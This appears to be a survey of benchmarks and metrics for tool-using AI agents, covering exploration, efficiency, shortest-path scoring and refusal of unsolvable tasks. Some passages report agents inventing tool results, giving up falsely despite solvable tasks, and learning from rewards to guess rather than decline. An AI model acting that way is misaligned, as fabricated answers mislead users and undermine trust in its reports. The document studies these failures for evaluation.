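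The first figure is high largely because an agent can't complete the goal until it has found the goal and the tasks leading to it, and it can find them only by exploring. Failure also produces exploration errors, because a successful run ends at the goal, while an agent that gets stuck can keep wandering until it has used three moves for every open cell on the map.

By contrast, an agent that never finds a pending task has no chance to make an exploitation error, so it can fail with a perfect exploitation score. Park and colleagues describe both error rates as summaries of behaviour that depend on the path an agent takes, rather than as complete measures for comparing agents.

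Many of the errors came from poor record-keeping. In another experiment, the researchers added a summary to each turn, listing the cells the agent had visited, the open cells it hadn't, and the tasks it could now complete. The agent could have worked this out from its earlier observations. With the summary, GPT-4.1's exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. An agent may therefore have a high exploration error rate because it has lost track of where it has been, not because it is reluctant to explore.

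The results may also change when names carry meaning. In a pasta-cooking version of the task, the researchers compared random names with names such as "Tomato Pasta". Meaningful names raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45% and lowered its exploration error rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with either set of names, but its exploration error rate rose from 0.181 with random names to 0.241 with meaningful ones.

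### Exploring a large collection of tools

An agent with thousands of tools can't read all their descriptions at once, so it has to search for the ones it needs. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can search by the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. Some are decoys that are described as unreliable. Every task needs at least five different tools, and the agent has 100 turns.

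The benchmark has 56 data types, which are kinds of information such as an order ID or a refund status. Three of its scores describe how the agent explores and calls tools:

- Explored data types: the average number of new data types that the agent has obtained or could reach with the tools it has found.
- Search-to-call ratio: all searches divided by all tool calls.
- Invalid tool call rate: the share of tool calls that the program can't read, that name a tool the agent hasn't found, that have the wrong argument names, or that need information the agent hasn't obtained.

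The invalid call rate is a version of the Tool Error Rate with a published list of what counts as invalid. In an example from the paper, an agent starts with a user ID and has to find an order ID, then a return request, then a refund status. It makes three searches and six calls, one of them invalid, and gives the right answer. It explores three new data types, with a search-to-call ratio of 0.5 and an invalid call rate of 16.7%.

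| Model | Accuracy | Explored data types | Search-to-call ratio | Invalid calls | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.06% | 27.41 | 1.59 | 0.68% | 19.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 25.34 | 2.80 | 8.27% | 31.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.19% | 25.16 | 10.44 | 2.94% | 57.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 20.65 | 2.70 | 6.28% | 22.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.96% | 19.20 | 2.22 | 21.47% | 19.13 |
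| Qwen3-32B | 2.75% | 18.54 | 1.59 | 10.05% | 12.03 |

The search-to-call ratio is a poor predictor of task success. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B have the same ratio, but one solves 77% of the tasks and the other fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash searches more than ten times for every call but explores fewer data types than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which uses a third as many turns.

The number of explored data types correlates much more strongly with accuracy (r = 0.902 across ten models). Some of this correlation is built in, because each successful step towards the answer makes more data types available. Exploring many data types is also not enough for high accuracy, since Llama-3.3-70B explores nearly as many as GPT-5.4 but solves about a third as many tasks.

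Liu and colleagues then blocked some of the useful tools. In place of a blocked tool, searches returned tools that gave an error, gave a wrong value such as a refund status of "tuna", or did a different job. At least one route to the answer always remained. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to about 30% when few routes were left, and to 11.36% when only the longest was left. Wrong values did the most harm. Agents never used an error message as an argument in a later call, but they used a wrong value as one 42.2% of the time after getting it.

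Searching more widely wouldn't have been enough to fix the failed runs, because the agents needed to choose better among the tools they had found. Most of these runs started well, then left every route to the answer. In tests without blocking, for 78.0% of the calls that made no progress, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to choose tools from their latest searches, even when they had found a better one earlier. When the researchers told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most gained less than five points.

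The models also failed in different ways. In 77.3% of its failures, GPT-5.4 reported that it couldn't find the answer, although it was told that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7% of its failures. These figures are for tests without blocking and exclude formatting failures. More searching might help GPT-5.4, but it probably wouldn't help Gemini 3.5 Flash.

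### Settling too soon

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents explored too little. The agents had a fixed number of queries to find the highest point on a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the best setting of a group of true-or-false variables. Each task contained tempting but mediocre solutions. The researchers compared the agents with programs a few lines long that explore first and then concentrate on the best result so far.

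With 48 queries, the program for the curve reached 97% of the maximum, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 72%. More reasoning didn't necessarily help, as GPT-5 mini scored 77% with minimal reasoning and 58% with medium reasoning.

In the task with variables, setting 4 of the 15 variables correctly earned two thirds of the score. A random guess gets all four right one time in 16, so 24 random guesses have a 79% chance of including at least one with all four right. Qwen2.5-7B instead kept making small changes to its first guess. It scored 45%, compared with 84% for a program that used half its queries for random guesses.

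Splitting the queries among independent runs and keeping the best result usually improved the score. On the tree, GPT-5 scored 63% in one run of 48 queries and 94% with four runs of 12. A single run could have made all the same queries, so the gain shows how poorly the model had been using them. Restarting presumably helped because it freed the model from its earlier choices.

These tasks are better at detecting too little exploration than too much, because the score is the best value the agent ever finds and a bad query uses up only that query. Most of the models were also small or had little reasoning, and stronger ones may do better.

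### Testing again or trying something new

When results are noisy, an agent can also learn by repeating a measurement. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates and 60 measurements. Each measurement had a random error of about 7%. At the end, the agent had to pick the best candidate. The next table gives the results on an artificial set of candidates, where the starting candidate had a value of 6.87 and the best had 8.76.

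| Agent | Measurements spent re-testing | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made opposite errors and ended up with almost equally good picks. Karim and Keon tell the errors apart by splitting the loss in much the same way as Grams and colleagues. Exploration loss is the difference between the best candidate overall and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the difference between the best one it measured and the one it picked. The three models that re-tested most lost mainly through exploration. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule, but it lost 0.38 through selection, compared with 0.23 for the rule, because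 it often trusted a single lucky reading. (With noisy readings, even a perfect decision-maker would have some selection loss.)

The models that re-tested heavily seem to have done so because they couldn't come up with new candidates. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements. When the researchers gave it a list of ten promising candidates it hadn't tried, it re-tested less, and the value of its pick rose by more than three units. On the artificial data, giving it a summary of its earlier readings had done little to change how much it re-tested. The list also gave the model candidates it would otherwise have had to find itself, so the improvement isn't evidence that it had learned to explore.

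The right amount of re-testing depends on the noise and on how close the best candidates are to each other. On the artificial candidates, the best setting of the scripted rule spent about a quarter of the measurements on re-tests. On two real proteins with the same level of noise, the best setting spent 1% or less. An agent that re-tests 20% of the time could therefore be re-testing too little in one laboratory and too much in another.

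### Searching when the record contains a clue

In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they have learned to shorten a search. They gave 28 tools meaningless names such as `fn_3d8a`, and agents had to discover each tool's function while completing five tasks. In one version, seven of the names changed places between tasks. Each tool's output kept its distinctive labels, so an agent could recognise a familiar tool under its new name.

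Suppose the names are numbered 1 to 7 and each tool moves to the next number, with tool 7 moving to name 1. The agent needs the tool it knew as 1. It calls name 1 and recognises the tool it knew as 7, so it tries name 7. It finds the tool it knew as 6 there, and continues this way until it finds the right tool under name 2. This takes six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for a random search. The agent doesn't need to know how many names have moved.

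Neither of the two strong models that Toh and colleagues examined closely used this method consistently. In runs that completed all five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80.8 actions when the names stayed fixed and 152.4 when they moved, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 115.8 and 193.6. Each change of names thus added about 18 or 19 actions, whereas they calculate that tracing the names would add about 4.25 on average. Both models still finished at least 90% of their runs, so little of the wasted search shows up in the success rate.

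The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculation assumes the agent has identified all 28 tools before any names move. After the first task, the two models had successfully used only about 21 and 22 of them. If they could recognise only those tools, they could have followed the whole chain less than a fifth of the time, though any single step would usually have pointed to the next name.

The models would have done better to explore more at the start. Identifying every tool takes 47 calls. An agent that did this during the first task and then traced each change would need about 85 actions for all five tasks, if its records stayed up to date. The models tried far more than the four tools the first task needs, but they left six or seven untried, so their records had gaps when the names moved.

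### When more exploration helps

More exploration is evidence of adaptability when the agent lacks information it needs and changes its search to find it, but it is wasteful when the agent already has what it needs or when another call can't return new information.

Evaluators can often distinguish these cases by checking when the necessary information first appeared in the log. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item that a user was referring to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the right item had turned up in a search. Once the item had turned up, the agents chose it 87% to 91% of the time. Wider searching would help on this task, but it helped little in PlanBench-XL, where agents had usually found a useful tool before they went wrong.

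An agent may also need to explore when nothing has failed. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigned 50 jobs, each to one of two other agents. Most agents settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. AES wouldn't detect this, because no call had failed.

Switching after a failure can be a mistake. In another version of ScrambleToolBench, 15% of valid calls timed out at random, so the sensible response was to repeat the call. Claude Sonnet 5 did so immediately after 71.8% of timeouts and completed every run. GPT-OSS 20B never did so immediately and solved no tasks, but it also solved none without the timeouts, so not retrying wasn't its only problem.

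## Chain length and efficiency

Lv and colleagues treat a lower Average Tool Chain Length (ATCL), the average number of tool calls per solvable task, as a sign of efficiency. But ATCL includes the tasks an agent gets wrong, so an agent can lower it by giving up early or making up an answer.

In the unchanged sandbox, chains got longer as training made the agents more accurate. The SFT agent went from 2.16 calls per task after 200 steps, the shortest chains of any version, to 2.88 after 800, while its accuracy rose from 66% to 82%. The RL agent went from 2.28 calls after 40 steps to 2.68 after 280, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 91%.

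### Shorter and longer chains in the OpenAgent tests

The next table shows the final RL agent's results in three of the tests. The last column is the number of calls per correct answer (ATCL divided by accuracy).

| Test | ATCL | Accuracy | Calls per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sandbox | 2.68 | 91.4% | 2.9 |
| Reversed lookups | 1.81 | 43.6% | 4.1 |
| Redirection from the distance tool | 3.15 | 88.9% | 3.5 |
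| Shortcut from name to phone number | 2.69 | 90.3% | 3.0 |
| Shortcut from coordinates to name | 2.55 | 92.5% | 2.8 |
| Shortcut from phone number to coordinates | 2.49 | 87.7% | 2.8 |

Lv and colleagues reversed the lookup tools that connect names, coordinates and phone numbers. For example, they replaced the tool that finds a name from a phone number with one that finds a phone number from a name. The RL agent's chain shortened by 0.87 calls, but the agent got fewer than half the answers right. Both agents often acted as if the lookups had not been reversed.

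Chain length doesn't reliably fall when accuracy drops. After 400 steps of SFT, the agent's accuracy fell from 81% to 13%, while its chain grew by 0.04 calls in the same test.

Reversing the lookups also changed how many calls the tasks need. Getting from a phone number to coordinates now takes one call instead of two, while getting from a name to coordinates takes two instead of one. A change in ATCL here therefore reflects both the agent's behaviour and the change in the tasks.

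When the distance tool redirected the agent to a substitute, the RL agent's average chain grew by 0.47 calls, and it kept 97% of its original accuracy. Most of the growth was unavoidable. If about 320 of the 880 tasks need the distance tool, as the AES averages suggest, one extra call on each adds 0.36 to the average. The SFT agent's average chain grew by only 0.02 calls because it rarely followed the redirection, and its accuracy was 58%. By ATCL alone, the SFT agent would appear to have handled the change more efficiently than the RL agent.

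The shortcut tests come closest to supporting "lower is better". Lv and colleagues added a tool that does the work of two existing ones, so a better plan makes fewer calls. With the shortcut from coordinates to name, the RL agent's chain shortened by 0.13 calls and its accuracy rose slightly. With the shortcut from phone number to coordinates, the chain shortened by 0.19 calls, but accuracy fell by almost four points. With the remaining shortcut, the chain didn't shorten, although the agent used the new tool for about 4% of its calls.

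Lv and colleagues conclude that the RL agent had dropped the sequences it memorised in training, because it had the lowest ATCL in these tests. But its chains were already shorter than the SFT agent's before the researchers added any shortcut. The change in length after the shortcuts were added is better evidence, and for the SFT agent it was at most 0.01 calls.

Shortcuts can also help agents outside this sandbox. Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, searched agents' logs for sequences of tool calls that many tasks share, such as finding an employee and then fetching one of their documents. They turned each common sequence into a single tool. On two benchmarks, this cut calls to the language model by up to 11.9% and raised success by up to 4.2 percentage points.

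A combined tool does the same work as the tools it replaces. The employee database gets the same two requests, but the agent's log contains one call instead of two. Two agents can therefore do the same work but have different ATCLs because their tools are designed differently.

### Comparing a run with the shortest path

Some tasks need more calls than others, so a measure of efficiency has to compare an agent's calls with what the task requires. The call expansion ratio and recovery cost both do this, but a better-known measure comes from research on robot navigation. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

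SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. For a tool-using agent, both lengths are numbers of calls. The maximum in the denominator prevents an agent from scoring above 1 on a task if it beats the reference.

Suppose three agents attempt three tasks whose shortest paths have 2, 4 and 6 calls.

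| Agent | Calls on each task | Tasks solved | ATCL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 5, 8 | All three | 5.0 | 0.85 |
| Wasteful | 4, 8, 12 | All three | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| Hasty | 2, 1, 1 | Only the first | 1.3 | 0.33 |

The careful agent's SPL is (2/2 + 4/5 + 6/8) ÷ 3 = 0.85. The hasty agent ranks first by ATCL but last by SPL.

SPL still combines success and efficiency, which a user may value differently. An agent that solves every task with twice the necessary calls scores 0.5, and so does one that solves half the tasks with no extra calls and fails the rest. Most people would prefer the first agent unless calls were very expensive, so evaluators should report the success rate as well.

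An evaluator can find the shortest path by first listing what each tool needs and produces. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) defines a valid path as a sequence of calls that reaches the goal and in which everything each tool needs comes from the starting information or the results of earlier calls. A program can try all paths of one call, then all paths of two, and so on, stopping at the first that reaches the goal. For the phone-number task, the search stops at two calls.

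Babu and Iyer used such paths to decide which tools an agent should see. In a test with 102 tasks and 100 tools, showing the agent only the next tool on the shortest path cut token use by about 90% compared with showing all the tools.

### When several paths are good

One of Babu and Iyer's tasks is to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. In the reference path, the agent searches for the appointment and then updates it. The test treats the tools for reading the appointment and checking the user's availability as distractors. But a good human assistant might well check that the user is free at 4 PM, and a score based on the shortest path would penalise an agent for doing so.

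Anthropic's engineers raise this objection to grading an agent's path. One reply is to list all the valid paths, which *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) works out from the dependencies between tools. In its example, an agent making a presentation about popular films must get the ranking, look up details of the films, then turn them into slides. It can create the empty presentation at any point before making the slides. This gives three possible orders with four steps, and two more paths with three steps in which the agent creates the presentation while making another call.

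The evaluator follows the agent's calls through a tree of these paths and discards the branches that no longer fit. It reports a success rate for completing any valid path and an optimality rate for completing one with the minimum number of calls. The agent can then choose any valid order without losing marks for success. (In the example, all five paths use the same four tools, so the shortest paths save steps rather than work.)

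But a call that fits none of the remaining branches ends the match, so an agent that makes a harmless extra check fails unless the test's designers listed that check as a possible step. Listing more paths therefore handles calls made in a different order better than it handles extra checks.

### The share of calls that contributed

Another approach is to specify the information an agent needs and let it choose how to get it. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Several people solved each task independently. The researchers combined the solutions into an evidence graph, which contains the facts, intermediate results and file changes that could help complete the task. Each item has an automatic check.

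A call gets credit if it is the first to satisfy one of these checks, or if it prepares for such a call, for example by cropping a receipt so that another tool can read the total. Failed calls, repeats and calls that produce nothing in the graph get no credit. The agent can read the receipt directly or use text-recognition software, and it doesn't have to find every item in the graph.

The effective interaction rate is the share of calls, excluding the final submission, that receive credit. It is calculated for each successful run and then averaged. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both answered correctly, but Sol received credit for 2 of its 3 calls (67%) and DeepSeek for 2 of its 15 (13%).

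The next table shows results for six of the 27 models on the 148 routine tasks, in which the agent follows known rules or standard procedures. A round is one turn of the language model, which can include several calls.

| Model | Accuracy | Effective interaction rate | Calls per task | Calls per round | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 0.93 | 331,000 |
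| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 | 1.09 | 282,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 | 2.07 | 224,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 | 2.04 | 827,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 | 1.27 | 743,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 | 1.30 | 2,860,000 |

All 27 models had lower accuracy and lower effective interaction rates on the other 43 tasks, which require the agent to work out a hidden structure or compare explanations. Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of these tasks. Astra averaged 26.2 calls with an effective interaction rate of 52.4%, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 62.4 calls with a rate of 33.9%.

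Each call counts once in the rate, however many facts it finds, so an agent that splits its work into many small calls can score higher than one that makes fewer calls. If an agent gets ten facts in one call and makes one useless call, its rate is 50%. If it gets the same ten facts in ten separate calls and makes one useless call, its rate is 91%.

The graph can also omit useful work. In a geometry task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded after 35 calls, of which only 8 earned credit. Some of the other calls may have helped it reject wrong answers, but the rate doesn't distinguish failed ideas from pointless repetition.

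### Calls, rounds and tokens

Terra made more calls per task than Astra or Sol but used fewer tokens, because an agent normally reprocesses its history in every round and Terra made about two calls per round. Across the models, the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did.

The difference between calls and rounds is especially clear in an audit of 32 receipts, a task that all four models in the next table completed correctly.

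| Model | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and read those. Terra read the receipts with 32 separate calls in only two rounds. Sol is more efficient if the text-recognition service charges per call, but Terra may be cheaper if the language model is the main expense. Fewer rounds don't guarantee a faster answer, because the software may run the calls in a round one after another.

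Token totals are also an imperfect measure of cost. The totals here count tokens read from a cache the same as tokens the model writes, although providers usually charge much less for cached tokens. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job should compare the actual bill and waiting time.

### How much one call helps

The effective interaction rate requires people to build a graph for each task. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, ask instead whether each call makes success more likely. They define the marginal tool utility of a call as

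Δ = probability of success with the call − probability of success without it

where both probabilities also take the earlier calls into account. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug. It reads a log that raises its chance to 50%, reads an irrelevant message that changes nothing, then finds an error that raises its chance to 90%. The three utilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.4. Tool efficiency is the share of calls with a positive utility, so here it is two thirds.

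Measuring these probabilities would mean restarting the agent many times before and after every call. Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 read the run up to each call and judge only whether the call had made success more likely. To find out whether a tool is useful overall, they subtracted the number of its calls that didn't help from the number that did.

The test used 25 software-debugging tasks. At first, the agent could consult system logs, developers' chat messages, and tickets describing bugs and features. The chat and tickets were then removed, followed by the logs. The results below are for GPT-5.3-Codex.

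| Sources available | Tasks solved | Calls to the sources | Mean tool efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 204 | 35.9% |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 87 | 72.0% |
| None | 6 of 25 | 0 | Undefined |

The judge had rated 52 log calls as helpful and 27 as unhelpful, for a net score of +25. Chat scored −35 and tickets −30. Removing the tools gave results consistent with these scores. The agent solved no fewer tasks without chat and tickets, but three fewer when the logs were also removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, solving 9 tasks with all the tools, 9 without chat and tickets, and 5 when the logs were also removed. These differences are small on 25 tasks, so they are better evidence that the agents could do without chat and tickets than of how much the logs helped.

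Tool efficiency doubled because the agent no longer had two sources that it had used badly, not because it got better at using the logs. The judge rated 66% of its log calls as helpful when it had all three sources and 67% when it had only the logs. Removing the other two sources still saved more than half the calls.

Counting helpful and unhelpful calls also doesn't measure how much each call helped. If an agent searches the chat ten times and finds the cause of the bug on the tenth search, chat may score −8, although the agent couldn't have fixed the bug without it. A developer who removed every tool with a negative score could remove one that matters on a few difficult tasks.

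### Comparing agents on the tasks they both solved

When calls are averaged only over successful runs, agents are measured on different sets of tasks. In the example with three agents, the careful agent averages 5 calls over its successes and the hasty agent averages 2. The hasty agent looks more efficient only because the shortest task was the only one it solved.

Averaging over all runs introduces a different bias, because it rewards an agent for giving up quickly. Dividing by the number of correct answers doesn't fully correct this. In the unchanged OpenAgent sandbox, the SFT agent made 3.3 calls per correct answer after 200 training steps and 3.5 after 800. The earlier version looks slightly more efficient, but it solved about 150 fewer tasks, and the extra tasks the later version solved were probably harder than average.

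A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both agents solved. The hasty and careful agents have one such task, and each used two calls on it, so there is no evidence that either is more efficient. Liu, Tan and colleagues made this comparison for several pairs of models.

| Pair | Tasks both solved | Calls per task | Difference in effective interaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2 and 18.9 | +8.2 points |
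| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 95 | 14.4 and 21.6 | +10.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 105 | 16.4 and 36.0 | +28.9 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0 and 29.7 | −2.6 points |

The gap in average calls between the two Kimi models depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Over all 191 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged about 39.5 calls and Kimi-K3 about 49.9, a gap of more than 10 calls. On the tasks they both solved, the gap was less than 3. Most of the overall difference therefore came from tasks that at least one of them failed.

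Comparing efficiency only on tasks that both models solved excludes 35 of the 162 tasks that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved, because Kimi-K3 failed them. These tasks are likely to be the harder ones, where an agent may have the most opportunity to waste calls. The comparison also ignores the cost of failures, which matters to a user who has to pay for them.

The tasks that both models solved differ from pair to pair, so the results don't combine into a ranking. Using only the tasks that every model solved would fix this, but one weak model could reduce the set to a few easy tasks. Evaluators can avoid hiding anything important by reporting the success rate, the number of calls on shared successes, and the number of calls on failures.

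### Putting a price on extra calls and turns

An extra question may annoy the user more than an extra database lookup. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for agents that book taxis in Chinese. Its score builds on SPL but has separate penalties for tool calls and for messages to the user, called turns.

For each of the 58 tasks, people took the agent's place and completed the booking with the same simulated user. The medians of their calls and turns became the reference levels. An agent's excess calls are the calls it makes above the reference, or zero if it makes fewer. Its excess turns work in the same way. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores

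U = 0.8838^(excess calls) × 0.7829^(excess turns)

Each excess call reduces the score by about 12%, and each excess turn by about 22%. In one run, an agent made 18 excess calls while booking a ride to a McDonald's, partly because it guessed the location five times before using the destination it had been given. It made no excess turns and scored 0.11. In another run, the user twice told the agent to handle the details, but the agent asked for the same address three times. That run had one excess call and seven excess turns, and scored 0.16.

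Han and colleagues estimated the two penalties from people's preferences. Annotators read pairs of successful runs on the same task and chose the more efficient one, without seeing the counts. The researchers gave each run an inefficiency score, C = a × excess calls + b × excess turns, and assumed that the probability of preferring run i to run j is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Cᵢ − Cⱼ)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as run j's score increases. The best-fitting values were a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448, which give the multipliers in the formula (e^(−0.1235) = 0.8838).

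On pairs from new tasks, the score agreed with the annotators' choices 78.7% of the time. When the runs differed in number of turns, it agreed 90.6% of the time. When they differed only in number of calls, the annotators preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 of the 22 pairs, so the score's agreement was 50%, the same as chance.

People still showed some consistency in judging which calls were wasteful. When a second annotator judged pairs that differed only in calls, the two annotators agreed on 78.3% of them. They could see whether an extra call had checked something useful or repeated a search, which a call count doesn't show. The sample is small and most of the judgements came from one person, but this is direct evidence against treating a lower ATCL as better when two agents both succeed.

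The score separates agents that have the same success rate. Two models each succeeded on 88.1% of attempts at the new tasks, but their average scores on successful runs differed by 11 points. The model with the highest success rate of all 24, at 87.4% over the full benchmark, ranked tenth for efficiency, mainly because it made excess calls.

### Training agents to make fewer calls

An agent trained with a penalty for tool calls may learn to stop calling tools. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CARE-PO* when they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with an existing method, OTC-PO. After 300 training steps, the model averaged only 0.01 tool calls per attempt. Smaller models with 9 and 4 billion parameters didn't collapse this way.

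OTC-PO compares each attempt with the correct attempt in the same group that used the fewest tool calls, so the standard gets stricter as the model makes fewer calls. If one attempt happens to guess the answer without using a tool, the standard for that group becomes zero calls. Once every attempt makes no calls, the efficiency reward is the same for all of them and no longer changes the model's behavior.

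CARE-PO instead sets a budget for each task before training. A language model takes a successful run, reduces it to the essential steps, and lists the evidence those steps find. The number of steps becomes the budget. During training, the cost of an attempt is

u = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ budget + share of the evidence not found

Repeated calls count twice because they appear in both terms in the brackets. The reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u). Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the reward stays within 0.5 of 1, however few or many calls the agent makes. A wrong answer earns a little credit for the evidence found, but always less than a correct one. The next table gives the rewards for a task with a budget of four calls.

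| Attempt | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 calls, all the evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
| Correct, no calls or evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls or evidence | 1 | 0 |

A lucky guess gets no bonus for saving calls, but guessing can still match the average reward from using tools. A model that guesses correctly half the time gets an average reward of 0.50. An agent that makes eight calls and succeeds 80% of the time gets about the same (0.8 × 0.62), excluding any credit for evidence in its failed attempts.

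As a further safeguard, Ye and colleagues put a known successful run into every group of training attempts, so that training can favour it if all the model's own attempts make no calls and fail. They also trained the model with a "low" or "high" effort label in the prompt and penalised calls more heavily under the low label. A user can then choose how sparingly the agent makes calls.

None of the three model sizes collapsed with this method. The next table gives results on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with several tools. The OTC-PO result for the largest model is from before that model collapsed.

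| Model size and training | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, untrained | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27 billion, OTC-PO | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| 27 billion, CARE-PO, low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27 billion, CARE-PO, high effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |
| 9 billion, untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9 billion, OTC-PO | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| 9 billion, CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9 billion, CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |

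"Untrained" here means without either efficiency method. At 9 billion parameters, more than half of the saving under low effort came from runs that had previously used all 20 permitted calls, almost always without reaching the right answer. But the agent also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that it answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

A language model judged that 21% of the calls the 9-billion-parameter agent dropped under low effort had been necessary. This agent also lost accuracy at both effort levels on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two steps. On one of them, 2WikiMultihopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% under high effort and to 63.2% under low effort.

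## Declining tasks that cannot be done

The Refusal Rate (RR) is the share of unsolvable tasks that an agent correctly declines. Lv and colleagues use it to measure boundary awareness, meaning whether an agent recognises that it can't do a task with the information and tools it has. They calculate it in a missing-condition test, where the request leaves out a necessary fact, and a fatal-error test, where a necessary tool fails and has no substitute.

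### Refusing, asking and inventing

Suppose a user asks how far a museum is from a hotel and what an adult ticket costs, and the distance tool is broken. The agent could respond in any of these ways:

- Refuse: explain that it can't complete the request.
- Report partial completion: give the ticket price and explain that the distance is unavailable.
- Give up too soon: report that the distance is unavailable when a spare distance tool is on its list.
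- Invent an answer: give a distance that no tool returned.

If the user had forgotten to name the hotel, the agent could also ask which one. A question is usually more useful than a refusal, because the user can answer it and still get the task done. RR has no separate category for questions or partial answers, and Lv and colleagues don't explain how Doubao, the language model that judged refusals, should treat either.

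Agents may seldom ask users for missing information. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of everyday tasks that people might delegate, examined 100 attempts in which the agent finished without a reply from the user. In 99 of them, the agent asked no substantive question, even though the user had information that the request left out.

### Refusal Rate in the OpenAgent tests

The table gives RR in the fatal-error test. Before training, Qwen refused 12.2% of the time. The last column is for agents that were also trained on altered examples, including refusals.

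| Training steps | SFT | SFT with altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| 400 | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| 600 | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Ordinary SFT almost eliminated refusals within 200 steps. Lv and colleagues describe both the SFT and RL agents as poor at refusing, but they show the RL agent's refusal rate only in a chart. The SFT agent's rate was also near zero when they replaced the distance tool with the real Amap service.

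The two agents fail differently. When told that the distance tool is not available, the SFT agent reports a distance as if the tool had worked. In the missing-condition test, it answers a question about the district ("adname") of an unnamed place with the word "adname". The RL agent acknowledges that the distance tool is unavailable, but then assumes a distance of about 10,000 metres and answers 10000.0. In another run with the same error, it correctly replies that it can't calculate the distance.

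Both invented distances count as the same failure under RR, but they need different fixes. The SFT agent has to learn to read the error, whereas the RL agent already read it and has to learn to act on it.

Lv and colleagues attribute the RL agent's behaviour to its reward, which was designed as if every task had an answer. The reward gives 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format. On a solvable training task, a well-formatted refusal therefore earns 0.2, while a well-formatted guess with probability p of being right earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average. The guess never earns less than the refusal, so the reward does not teach the agent to refuse.

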